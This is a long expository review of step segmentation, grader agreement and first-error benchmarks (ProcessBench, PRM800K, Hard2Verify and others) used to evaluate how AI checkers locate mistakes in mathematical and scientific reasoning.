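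When divided by purpose, all of this belongs to step 3. The passage was printed to illustrate segmentation, but it also contains a mistake. The denominator should be (x + 2) + (y − 1)i, and the model writes (x + 2) + yi. The first false statement is therefore in step 12 when the passage is divided at blank lines and in step 3 when it is divided by purpose. A grader using blank lines could approve steps 9 to 11, but under the model's own division the same text would be part of a wrong step.

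Neither division is wrong. Step 9 is only the first half of a sentence, so it contains little to judge, and Xiong and colleagues argue that such fragments make poor units for a checker. They also had a practical reason to prefer fewer steps, because they labeled each step by sampling 16 continuations from it. Labeling the data for their larger model took about 14 days on eight high-end graphics processors. Going from 9.6 steps per solution to 6.0 saves nearly 60 continuations.

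### How ProcessBench evened out its steps

The solutions that Zheng and colleagues collected had steps of very uneven size. Experts can't apply one standard to all these steps, since there is much more to check in a long paragraph than in half a sentence.

To fix this, Zheng and colleagues removed every line break and told an open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to insert new paragraph breaks without changing the content. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they discarded any solution whose final answer changed. A small change to an intermediate line could remain after this check, but it would do little harm to the labels because the experts graded the reformatted text.

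The new breaks can't guarantee one inference per step. For example, a break after the false identity in the cosine step discussed earlier would have separated the mistake from two moves that follow validly from it.

The procedure also can't guarantee that another model, or the same model on another day, would put the breaks in the same places. The experts saw only one version of each solution, so their labels give the error's position in that version only. Steps may still differ in size between groups of problems. Flawed solutions average 5.3 steps for grade-school problems and 8.9 for problems from OlympiadBench, one of the two olympiad-level groups. Some of that difference must come from longer arguments, but the counts don't show whether each step in the harder group also contains more reasoning.

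### Do different cuts produce different labels?

The twelve-inference example shows that step size must, in principle, change where an error appears to be, but the evidence from real solutions is indirect. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends splitting solutions into steps at blank lines as common practice, but acknowledges that direct tests of segmentation methods are still limited.

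The closest comparison doesn't involve errors. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) labels parts of a model's reasoning by the kind of thinking they contain, such as deriving a result or organizing information. For 100 reasoning traces, the researchers compared paragraphs with sentences:

| | Paragraphs | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Units per trace | 111.7 | 182.3 |
| Units with only one kind of thinking | 73.2% | 89.0% |

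Splitting solutions by sentence took 63% more annotation and still left 11% of units mixed. The overall distribution of labels changed little, with the largest shift about 6%. This is mildly reassuring for counting types of reasoning, but less relevant to locating the first error, because one misplaced boundary can change a solution's only error label while hardly affecting an average over thousands of units.

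Another approach, used in *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), is to merge consecutive steps that already have labels and give the longer steps new labels, so that a reward model can learn from steps of several sizes. The paper's example has seven steps, of which the fourth and seventh are wrong. If all seven are merged, the merged step takes the label of the last one. This makes sense for a whole solution, because the last step contains the answer. But if the same rule applied to steps 4 to 6, the merged step would be labeled positive because step 6 is correct, and the label would no longer show the mistake in step 4. Under the usual rule that one false inference makes a step wrong, the merged step would be negative.

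Neutral labels make merging harder still. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) merges only two steps at a time because the researchers could not find clear rules for longer combinations. With three possible labels per step, there are nine ways to label two steps and 81 ways to label four. Someone has to decide how to label a merged step made from one positive, one neutral and two negative steps. Both projects derive the coarse labels from the fine labels by rule, so the coarse labels can't show whether a person reading the longer step would have noticed the same mistake.

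Tests of automatic checkers instead vary how much of a solution the checker judges at once. In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a checker that reads a solution one unit at a time and stops at the first unit it rejects. They argue that small units locate errors more precisely, but that ordinary prose is hard to divide into them reliably. In their main experiments, they therefore used single additions as units for an arithmetic task and whole paragraphs for ProcessBench.

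The arithmetic task starts with a row of four-digit numbers and adds each pair of neighbors to make the next row, until one number is left. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions. On problems of that size, Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 when it checked the whole calculation at once and 98.1 when it checked one addition at a time. The score combines accuracy on correct and on flawed solutions, and 100 is perfect. On the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, the score rose from 48.9 to 62.2. Checking in small pieces evidently helps, but the experiment varied only how much the model read at a time. Both methods chose from the same additions or paragraphs when locating an error.

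Barkallah and colleagues tested how much of the surrounding text a checker needs. They had a model judge the original steps of a proof one by one, given either the whole solution or only the problem and the step. The model did worse on both measures when it had only the problem and the step. Without the earlier steps, it also can't mark a step wrong for relying on a previous mistake. A checker working on small units with little context may therefore disagree with a human grader even when both divide the proof into the same steps.

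### Long reasoning traces

Step size matters more for models that reason at length before answering. Xiong and colleagues observe that splitting at blank lines divides the output of most such open models into more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each. A person who labels every step has to make more than 150 decisions, many of them about remarks like "let me check that".

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) labels larger sections instead. Its benchmark, DeltaBench, has 1,236 traces from models such as DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The researchers first cut each trace into steps at blank lines. GPT-4 then grouped the steps into sections, each meant to be an independent subtask, and briefly summarized each one. Traces have 16 sections on average, with a range of 2 to 53.

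The average trace is 4,418 tokens long, so a section contains about 276 tokens, which would be around nine steps at 30 tokens per step. A random guess at the location of a single error would be right about one time in 16 with sections and one in 150 with steps.

He and colleagues recover some of the lost detail. When annotators found an error in a section, they also recorded the number of the first step where it occurs, explained the mistake and wrote a correction. They labeled every section of the trace, even after finding an error. In the three-step version of the example, such a label would place the error in the fourth inference of section 2. Recording the location only in faulty sections saves work, as does splitting only the steps that fail. The benchmark tests models only on finding the faulty sections, though, so a model can succeed without locating the mistake within a section.

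How independent the sections are still depends on how GPT-4 divided them. If one section ends with a wrong assumption and the next section uses it, the annotator has to decide which section contains the error.

### When the mistake shows later

OpenAI's instructions for PRM800K include a small example of this difficulty. The problem is to solve x² + x = 0, which has the solutions 0 and −1. A model writes three lines:

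1. The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0.
2. If x is not 0, dividing by x gives x + 1 = 0.
3. Answer: x = −1.

OpenAI rates the first line Great. The second can also be Great, because nothing in it is false, or perhaps Okay, because it leaves the reader unsure what happens if x is 0. The answer is Bad because the solution never considered x = 0.

The mistake in the first solution is that the model set aside the case x = 0 in line 2 and never dealt with it. Line 2 is acceptable if the solver deals with that case later. OpenAI also gives an example of a proof that uses the same second line, returns to x = 0 at the end, and gets a Great on every line. Because the mistake is an omission, it has no position of its own. A rule that marks the first false claim places it at the answer, the first line that isn't true without the missing case.

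Small changes in wording or layout would move the label. Without the words "if x is not 0", line 2 would be a false inference, and the first error would come one step earlier. If lines 2 and 3 were a single line, the step that dropped the case would also be the step where its absence shows.

The same can happen with a plainly false statement. In the twelve-inference example, suppose that inference 8 gives a wrong but believable value and that inference 11 uses it to calculate a negative length. With one inference per step, a checker that notices only the impossible length would name step 11 instead of step 8. It would name step 6 instead of step 4 if the solution were divided into six steps, and step 3 instead of step 2 if it were divided into three. Larger steps put the checker's answer fewer steps away from the error, but the answer is wrong at all three sizes.

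### Searching for the origin

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, designed a method for this problem. They argue that a checker that moves forward through a solution tends to reject the step where an error becomes visible, which may come after the step that introduced it. Their method, PRO, looks in both directions:

1. A model checks whether each step follows from the problem and the steps before it, and whether it gives a valid basis for the next step.
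2. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the model divides that step and the next one into smaller pieces and checks again. This shows whether the conflict was only an effect of coarse steps.
3. The model lists up to five steps where the error could have started, including the one that the first two stages flagged.
4. It rewrites each candidate and tests whether the repaired step fits with its neighbors.
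5. It uses the results to choose the most likely origin.

Wang and colleagues prove that adding the second check can never make the first warning come later. This follows from the definitions, because the method keeps every existing reason for a warning and adds another. The proof doesn't show that the earlier warning is in the right place, so the method needs its later stages.

Applied to x² + x = 0, the method should flag line 2, which is true but doesn't justify the answer that follows. The repair test should then point back to line 3. If the model rewrites line 2 as "x = 0 or x + 1 = 0", the answer x = −1 still doesn't follow. If it rewrites the answer as "x = 0 or x = −1", everything fits. The search for an origin and the rule about the first false claim would then agree on line 3. (This is a reading of the method, not a result from the paper.)

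Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a medical question about why a ten-year-old boy with diabetes has lost his insulin-producing beta cells. The corrupted solution commits to a causal claim too early, in step 2. Steps 3 and 4 give plausible facts about the immune system, and step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", although furosemide is a diuretic drug. The forward checker from *Graph of Verification* flagged step 5, while PRO flagged step 2, matching the reference label.

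Steps 2 and 5 in this example may contain two separate mistakes, because the unsupported causal claim in step 2 doesn't explain why the solution later confuses insulin with a diuretic. Step 2 might also be unjustified rather than false. A grader who marks only false claims would then choose step 5, and one who penalizes justification gaps would choose step 2.

Wang and colleagues ran a larger test on the 400 grade-school solutions in ProcessBench and 450 medical solutions, half of which had an error inserted. The table compares PRO with the forward checker. Its counts are calculated from the published percentages.

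| Model | Grade school: more first errors located (of 207) | Grade school: more correct solutions rejected (of 193) | Medical: more first errors located (of 225) | Medical: more correct solutions rejected (of 225) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | 1 | 33 | 4 |

PRO located more first errors in seven of the eight comparisons, but it usually rejected more correct solutions too, so part of the gain may come from the checker flagging errors more readily. The medical results with Llama are the best evidence for the method, because PRO located 33 more errors there while rejecting only four more correct solutions.

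DeepSeek-V3.2 located errors about as well as PRO when it read the whole solution at once. It named the right step exactly as often on the grade-school problems and slightly more often on the medical ones, but it rejected many more correct solutions. A model that reads to the end before deciding can already use later steps to judge earlier ones.

Wang and colleagues tested PRO with parts removed, using Qwen2.5-32B on the grade-school problems. The full method located 68% of first errors. This fell to 51% without the division into smaller pieces and to 45% without the final choice among candidates. With all three additions removed, it located 56%, so checking both directions without choosing an origin was worse than adding nothing. The separate forward checker also located 68% with this model, so the full method only matched it.

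Wang and colleagues also compared PRO with the forward checker on the addition task from *Graph of Verification*, using Llama 3.3. PRO scored about one point lower with two starting numbers and ten points higher with eight. They take this as a sign that PRO helps more when errors can spread further. That may be true, but a wrong sum is already visible in the addition that contains it, and longer calculations give a checker more chances to make a mistake. Some of the improvement could come from rechecking suspicious places.

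None of these tests measures how often the origin and the first visible sign of an error are in different steps. Each test uses an existing label for the first error as the correct answer, either from ProcessBench's experts or from the place where someone inserted a mistake. For these data, "origin" therefore means the first wrong step, and the method is a way to find that step more reliably. OpenAI's equation is different because no line before the answer is wrong. An annotator could mark the answer as the first false claim and note that the case x = 0 disappeared after line 2, so that later users could choose either position.

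## How often do expert graders agree on the first wrong step?

On hard problems, two qualified graders name the same first wrong step only about half the time, though they usually agree on whether the solution contains an error. On simple mechanical tasks, they almost always agree. Published figures can overstate agreement because researchers often drop the solutions that caused the most disagreement.

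### Physics solutions

Yeadon and colleagues ran a pilot before labeling their main dataset. The lead author prepared worked examples by labeling the solutions to three questions, and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently graded 18 model-written solutions to six other questions. The table shows how often a pair of annotators gave the same judgment.

| Judgment | Pairs that agreed |
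|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is right | 93.0% |
| Whether the solution contains an error | 85.9% |
| The exact first wrong step | 43.4% |
| The first wrong step, give or take one | 64.3% |

When annotators disagreed over the exact step, they chose neighboring steps about 37% of the time. Two people picking different steps at random from a ten-step solution would choose neighbors 20% of the time, so the annotators were often looking at the same part of the argument, although most of their disagreements were more than one step apart.

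Eighteen solutions is a small sample. The annotators also had no rule for exploratory steps, because the group settled on one only after the pilot, so better instructions might have raised the figures.

The main study can't show how often expert graders agree on the first wrong step. Physicists returned 204 annotations covering 198 solutions, so nearly every one of those solutions had only one human grader. After the researchers excluded some questions, 174 of the 237 remaining solutions had a human label.

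Language models provided the second opinion. Claude Opus 4.8 labeled every solution, GPT-5.5 produced objections to those labels, and Claude produced responses. GPT-5.5 also labeled the solutions separately, and Claude gave a final verdict based on all of this material. The physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was right in 95.6% of cases and on whether the solution contained an error in 79.3%. When both identified a wrong step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choices.

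The lead author then decided the final labels without seeing which side had proposed each one. For 42 of the 237 solutions, the label was the author's own ruling. This happened for 67% of the solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning (16 of 24), compared with 12% of the others (26 of 213).

One likely reason is that a correct final answer doesn't alert a grader to an error in the reasoning. Another is that in eight of the 24 solutions, the error was in an exploratory branch or was later repaired. Under a different rule, those eight might be labeled as having no error. Solutions with a right answer and bad reasoning are especially useful for testing a checker, but here most of their labels depend on one person's decision.

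### Correcting for luck

The pilot annotators also rated each solution's coherence, and 92.2% of their ratings were the same value. Two people who assigned that value at random, equally often, would agree at least 85% of the time. Yeadon and colleagues dropped the rating because it carried almost no information.

Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this kind of luck. Let pₒ be the share of cases on which graders agree, and pₑ the share on which they would agree if they assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they really did. Then

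κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two graders and Fleiss' kappa is for larger groups. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement, although the cutoff is arbitrary.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is much more common than the others. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how models handle familiar puzzles, three people checked reasoning steps for errors. Pairs of them agreed 89% to 93% of the time, averaging 90.7%. If they marked half the steps as wrong, that average would give a kappa of 0.81. If they marked only 5% as wrong, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, and kappa would be 0.02.

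*PHANTOM RECALL* also instructed its evaluators to mark an error when they were uncertain. A rule like this can raise agreement by settling doubtful cases in advance, without making evaluators better at finding mistakes. It also gives doubtful steps and actual errors the same label, as OpenAI's 30-second test did for PRM800K.

Graders are less likely to agree by chance when naming a step, because there are more options. For the physicists and the model debate, 51.4% raw agreement and a chance rate of 15.1% give a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.43.

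An audit in *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) shows how much kappa can vary between kinds of step. The paper studies models that answer questions by searching for documents. The researchers used an open model, QwQ-32B, to label each step good or bad, then checked those labels by having Claude Opus 4.7 grade a sample under the same instructions. The figures below therefore compare two models, not two people.

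| Type of step | Steps | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Searching | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

On reasoning steps, the models agreed on 28 of 50, when chance would have given about 25. Kim and colleagues attribute the low agreement to how subjective it is to judge whether a piece of reasoning adds "new useful information". Their instructions count a reasoning step as bad if it only restates something, so the models had to judge usefulness as well as truth. OpenAI's labelers had to make a similar choice between Great and Okay.

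Because the sample is only 50 steps, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 69%. The researchers also graded 50 full solutions and matched QwQ-32B on 84% of the step labels. They don't break that figure down by type of step, so it can't show whether people find the reasoning steps equally hard to judge.

### What discarding hides

Zheng and colleagues used a stricter procedure for ProcessBench. Their experts had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial, and three of them graded each solution. If the three disagreed, a fourth expert graded it, then a fifth if needed, until three had given the same result. The table shows how often the first three all agreed.

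| Source of the problems | Solutions with an error | Error-free solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Experts agreed less on harder problems, whether or not the solution had an error. The gap between the two columns is partly because three experts agree that a solution is error-free if none of them finds a mistake, but to agree on an error in an Omni-MATH solution, they have to choose the same step out of eight or nine.

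These percentages also cover only the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, including every one on which no three of five experts agreed. Across all four groups, the first three experts were unanimous on about 66% of the remaining solutions. If they were unanimous on almost none of the discarded ones, the rate for all graded solutions would be about 46%.

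If five experts all see an error but split 2–2–1 over where it begins, the solution is discarded. The remaining benchmark therefore has a larger share of mistakes with an obvious location than the solutions models write.

Some ambiguous solutions remain anyway. If steps 4 and 5 are equally defensible as the first error and each expert picks one at random, at least three of any five experts must pick the same step, so the solution always stays in the benchmark. In a quarter of such cases, the first three experts all agree and the label looks as reliable as any other, even though a second panel would choose the other step half the time. If three steps are equally defensible, the procedure discards 37% of such solutions and gives the rest a single label.

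In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the critical error in 110 attempts by AI agents at software engineering tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The analysis excluded the 24 attempts in which no two annotators chose the same step. Among the other 86, pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. Including the 24 would lower pairwise agreement to about 52%.

The annotators agreed much more closely on τ²-Bench, another collection of agent tasks, where kappa was 0.91. The researchers attribute the difference to the length of the SWE-Bench Pro attempts and the amount of code in them.

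There is good reason to discard disputed items, because a benchmark that accepts only one answer shouldn't penalize a checker for choosing the other of two defensible steps. But disputed items are also the best evidence of where the labeling rule is unclear. If benchmarks published every grader's answer, people could test checkers on the clear cases and study the disputed ones. They could also tell a 3–0 vote from a 3–2 vote, which they can't do from the majority label alone.

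### Choosing graders who agree

OpenAI screened the people who labeled most of PRM800K. Its researchers marked the steps that could reasonably be labeled incorrect in a set of quality-control questions. Candidates labeled 30 of these questions, and OpenAI admitted those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. It then hid 10 to 20 more quality-control questions in each round of labeling, removed people whose quality dropped too far, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes.

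That 75% is a minimum for agreement with the researchers, not a measure of agreement between labelers. If two labelers each matched the researchers on 75% of questions, and their mistakes were independent, both would match on only 56%. Because the test was about incorrect steps, a labeler could also pass it without consistently distinguishing positive steps from neutral ones.

The main purpose of screening is to remove careless labelers, but it can also remove careful ones who interpret the instructions differently. The remaining labelers may therefore agree partly because researchers selected them for sharing one interpretation. This is fine if the aim is to apply a particular rule consistently, but their agreement is a poor guide to whether mathematicians in general would agree with the labels.

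Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) set an even higher threshold in *MathDebugger*, excluding the work of any annotator whose accuracy against the final consensus fell below 90%. They recruited ten reviewers and 30 graduate students in science and engineering. Two annotators independently judged each item, and experts settled disagreements. The annotation took two months and cost about $50,000.

Annotators agreed on whether a model's answer was correct with a kappa of 0.87 for questions based on GSM8K and 0.76 for questions based on MATH. For incorrect answers, they also classified the earliest error as one of logic, calculation or expression. Kappa for these types ranged from 0.70 to 0.91.

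Those values are high, but the task is easier than naming a step, because two graders who blame different lines can still agree that the problem is one of logic. Liang and colleagues also excluded items with several independent errors that annotators couldn't reliably order. For example, if an argument has two branches with a mistake in each, it may be unclear which mistake comes first. They use the earliest one in either branch, and drop the item if that doesn't work.

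### Tasks with almost no disagreement

Graders without expertise can agree almost perfectly if the task is simple enough. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset built from model-written solutions to five kinds of task. People labeled the solutions for four of them: sorting words alphabetically, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction and arithmetic with several operations. At least three annotators without specialist knowledge looked for the first mistake in each solution, and the majority decided the label.

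Tyen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but allows for different numbers of graders per item:

| Task | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Word sorting | 0.979 |
| Shuffled objects | 0.998 |
| Logical deduction | 0.996 |
| Arithmetic | 0.984 |

These tasks were chosen partly because mistakes in them were likely to be unambiguous. The results show that people can apply a first-error rule consistently, but these results can't be used to estimate agreement on olympiad proofs or research physics.

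One of their examples also helps in thinking about step size. A model has to sort the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" alphabetically. In its fourth step it correctly puts "phone" before "ponderosa", but then gives the full order as "credulity", "phone", "ponderosa", leaving out "hypochlorite". The step contains one correct inference and one incorrect one, but it should be easy to grade because the missing word is easy to see and, under the labeling rule, any mistake makes a step wrong. A multi-inference step causes disagreement only if graders might miss the false part or the rule doesn't cover it.

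### Mathematicians judging the same proof

Perhaps the annotators in these studies simply aren't expert enough. Studies of professional mathematicians make that explanation less convincing.

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

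All of these people had the background to understand undergraduate calculus. The difference between applied and pure mathematicians suggests that they had different standards for a proof, as the paper's title implies. Some may also have missed a flaw that others found. That would fit the difference in confidence, since a person who rejects a proof can usually point to a specific problem, while a person who accepts it has only failed to find one. But we can't tell from confidence alone how many people applied a different standard and how many missed a flaw.

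Later work found more consensus. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments qualified as proofs. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and one that relied on a computer, but there was a strong consensus that typical proofs using standard methods were valid. They regarded the two disputed arguments as unusual and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently.

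The two results are compatible because mathematicians can agree to accept ordinary, sound proofs and still disagree about an argument with a possible flaw. Similarly, the ProcessBench experts agreed much more often on error-free solutions than on flawed ones. Most of the solutions that matter for locating the first error are the kind that experts find harder to agree on.

Agreement can also depend on the form of the question. In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021), 38 mathematicians compared proofs of the same proposition by how well each explained it. Their agreement was extremely high, although explanatory value sounds more subjective than validity.

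They used comparative judgment, a method in which people choose the better of two items and the researchers combine many such choices. A comparison doesn't require a shared threshold. A strict grader and a lenient one may put three proofs in the same order and still disagree about which ones pass. A first-error label requires a threshold at every step, because each grader has to decide when a doubt is serious enough to stop. (Combining many judgments also averages out individual differences, so agreement of this kind isn't directly comparable to kappa between two graders.)

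All three studies concern whole proofs, so they provide evidence that standards differ among experts but don't measure how often two mathematicians would mark the same line.

### Difficulty, rules or step size?

The low agreement in the physics pilot (43.4%) could come from any of the three difficulties described earlier: errors that graders can't see, rules that don't settle every case, and steps too large for one label.

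Overlooked errors can cause more disagreement than one might expect. In *Missci* (2024), a study of arguments that misrepresent scientific publications, three annotators looked for faulty lines of reasoning. Each argument contained 2.4 on average, and a single annotator typically found 72.5% of the faulty lines in the final combined list.

Suppose a solution has two errors, and each grader independently notices each one 72.5% of the time. Two graders will then agree on whether the solution contains an error 86% of the time, but they will give the same location only 57% of the time. Often this is because one of them missed the first error and reported the second, even though they have no difference of opinion about either step. The 72.5% figure comes from outside mathematics, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that graders can agree much less on location than on detection even when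 the rule is clear.

Jacovi and colleagues read the disputed steps in REVEAL to look for causes of disagreement. They sorted the possible causes into 13 categories, and a step could have more than one. Among disputed judgments of logic, about 29% involved an invalid inference in a previous step. In these cases, the annotator has to decide how to label an error carried forward. Stopping at the first error avoids these cases completely, so it probably removes a good deal of disagreement without making any step easier to understand.

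The other common causes of disagreement on logical steps were problems with calculations or units and unclear standards of comparison. A calculator might resolve the first, but the second needs a better rule. Jacovi and colleagues also suggest that annotators who know the subject would disagree less about both the content and what counts as equivalent.

*ARBOR* (2026) contains a smaller analysis of the same kind. Its method flags steps in long reasoning where a model has failed in a particular way, such as abandoning a line of thought. Four language-technology researchers judged whether each flagged step showed the stated failure, with "undecided" as an option. They confirmed 110 of the 176 flags on which they reached a decision.

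The researchers then traced all the rejected flags from the first annotator. The counts are small, but the causes are quite different from each other:

- In five cases, the model was still finishing something, and the annotator read its doubt as part of that.
- In three, the annotator drew a definition differently.
- In three, the software had mislabeled the step. Two of these steps combined several actions, and the software had treated each as one.
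- In one, the model had abandoned an approach for a reason that was true.

At least two of these 12 rejections therefore involved a step that contained too much, and three involved the definition. The undecided option was also useful, because annotators couldn't decide from the text on 11 other cards about abandoned approaches. Forcing them to choose would have made missing information look like disagreement.

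Conclusions drawn from reading disputed cases still depend on the researchers' opinion about what went wrong. An experiment that changes one thing at a time would give stronger evidence. ProcessBench and MathDebugger come close to doing this for difficulty, because each used the same rule for easier and harder problems. Unanimity on error-free solutions fell from 95.9% on easier problems to 80.1% on harder ones, and kappa on answers fell from 0.87 to 0.76. This is decent evidence that difficulty matters, but harder problems also have longer solutions and leave more room for disputes about what needs proof.

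A cleaner test of difficulty would have two groups grade the same solutions under the same rule, but give only one group reference solutions like those the ProcessBench experts had. If that group agreed more often, some of the other group's disagreement must have come from not knowing what was true.

Another approach is to insert errors at known locations. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used language models to insert errors into published machine-learning papers, each invalidating a central claim. They wanted errors with a definite location, which retraction notes often don't give. If researchers gave such texts to human graders, a grader who passed over the altered passage would have missed the error. Two graders who both described the error correctly but marked different steps would disagree about the labeling rule or the step boundaries.

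A paper may contain errors besides the inserted ones, so Xi and colleagues chose papers that had passed peer review to reduce that risk. Yeadon and colleagues used only natural errors in their physics study because inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make.

Researchers could test the rule itself by showing each grader the other's objection after both have finished. A grader who replies "I missed that" had overlooked something. If both accept the same facts but keep their original labels, they are applying different rules. The annotators in *TRAJDEBUG* wrote a short explanation for every step they selected, so that the team could check disagreements against the evidence. Written reasons like these would make the comparison fairly easy.

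The effect of step size needs a different test, because graders can only choose from the steps they see. Graders could instead highlight the exact words or symbols that are wrong in an undivided solution. Researchers could then divide the solution into steps in different ways and count how often two graders' highlights fell in the same step. If two graders highlight the same equation and its justification, but one starts a line earlier, putting those lines in one step should remove the disagreement. If they highlight different claims, merging the lines would only hide the disagreement.

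## What do first-error benchmarks measure?

First-error benchmarks measure how often a checker picks the same first wrong step as the human annotators. A checker that correctly flags a solution as flawed but marks the wrong step gets no credit, so the score depends on both detecting errors and agreeing with the annotators about where they begin. Most published scores are for models from 2024 and 2025. On ProcessBench, the best model of 2024 already matched the labels about as often as a single expert did.

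### The task and the score

Each item in ProcessBench is a problem with a solution divided into steps. The checker has to return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 of these items. They calculate a, the share of flawed solutions in which the checker names exactly the labeled step, and b, the share of error-free solutions for which it returns −1. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

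score = 2ab / (a + b)

A checker that locates 60% of errors and accepts 90% of error-free solutions scores 72%, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies (2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5). Researchers call this score F1, although F1 usually combines precision and recall. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower accuracy, so a checker can't do well by accepting everything. On Omni-MATH, Llama 3 70B accepted 91.7% of error-free solutions but located only 11.2% of errors. It scored 20.0%, while an ordinary average would have been about 51%.

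A checker gets no credit for picking a step next to the labeled one. In the cosine solution described earlier, the label is the third step, so a checker that picks the fourth scores zero, the same as one that finds no error.

First-error accuracy treats naming the wrong step and accepting a flawed solution as equally wrong. Suppose two checkers each read 100 flawed solutions and name the right step in 60. In the other 40, the first checker names a neighboring step, while the second accepts the solution as error-free. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but the first is much more useful for finding solutions that need a second look, because it noticed that all 100 were flawed. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses the same score but gives separate names to accepting a flawed solution, naming the wrong step and rejecting a correct solution.

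Models with similar scores can also differ in how often they reject error-free solutions. On Omni-MATH, GPT-4o scored 53.5 and Qwen2.5-72B scored 52.2. GPT-4o located more errors (45.2% against 36.6%), but it rejected about a third of the error-free solutions, compared with about a tenth for Qwen2.5-72B.

The way researchers query a model also affects its score. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 71.5 across the four groups of problems when Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight answers, but 49.1 when it gave one answer, always choosing the likeliest next token. GPT-4o and o1-mini answered only once, so the published ranking doesn't compare models under quite the same conditions. o1-mini still came first, with 87.9.

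### Right answers with wrong steps

Half of the ProcessBench solutions in each group reached the right final answer, and the annotators found errors in many of them:

| Source of the problems | Right-answer solutions | With an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 (3.5%) |
| MATH | 500 | 94 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 (51.8%) |

This finding is about the open Qwen and Llama models of 2024. Zheng and colleagues also sampled solutions to keep the weakest and strongest models from dominating, so 51.8% isn't the error rate of any particular model.

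In the physics study, which is more recent, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 154 solutions with a right answer, and 24 of them (15.6%) contained a reasoning error. The subject was different and the rule was more lenient about missing justification, so this doesn't establish that models have improved.

Yeadon and colleagues also sorted the 24 errors by their role in the solution. Besides the eight exploratory or repaired errors mentioned earlier, seven were in side claims and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't affect the answer. Only two were substantial failures in the argument for the answer, but a first-error label doesn't distinguish them from the others.

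The first error in a solution may therefore not be the one that determines the final answer. Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators an example in which step 2 uses a fall height of 2R instead of the R given in the problem. Step 7 makes a separate mistake about a displacement, and that mistake determines the numerical answer. The correct label is still step 2. They chose this rule because deciding which error made the answer wrong would require a second, less reliable judgment. A checker that reports only the mistake in step 7 scores zero, even though that mistake determines the answer.

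### Three tasks on one set of proofs

For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten recent competition problem sets, including the 2025 IMO and the 2024 Putnam. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each write one solution per problem, and kept 200 of the 240 solutions. Annotators spent an average of 90 minutes grading each solution. They marked 780 of the 1,860 steps incorrect and found no incorrect steps in 42 solutions.

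Pandit and colleagues dropped solutions with only a few long, dense steps, among others. Dropping them made the labels more informative but also removed many of the multi-inference steps that a checker would encounter in practice, so the benchmark may make locating errors look easier than it is.

The remaining solutions support three tasks, and all three use the harmonic mean.

| Task | What the checker has to get right | GPT-5's score |
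|---|---|---|
| Label the steps | Whether each step is correct | 85.8 |
| Judge the solution | Whether it contains any wrong step | 89.5 |
| Name the first error | The exact step, or that there is none | 69.7 |

Suppose a nine-step proof goes wrong at step 4 and every later step depends on the mistake. A checker that accepts steps 1 to 4 and rejects steps 5 to 9 labels eight of the nine steps correctly. It also correctly judges the whole solution to be wrong. But it gets no credit for locating the first error, because it places that error at step 5.

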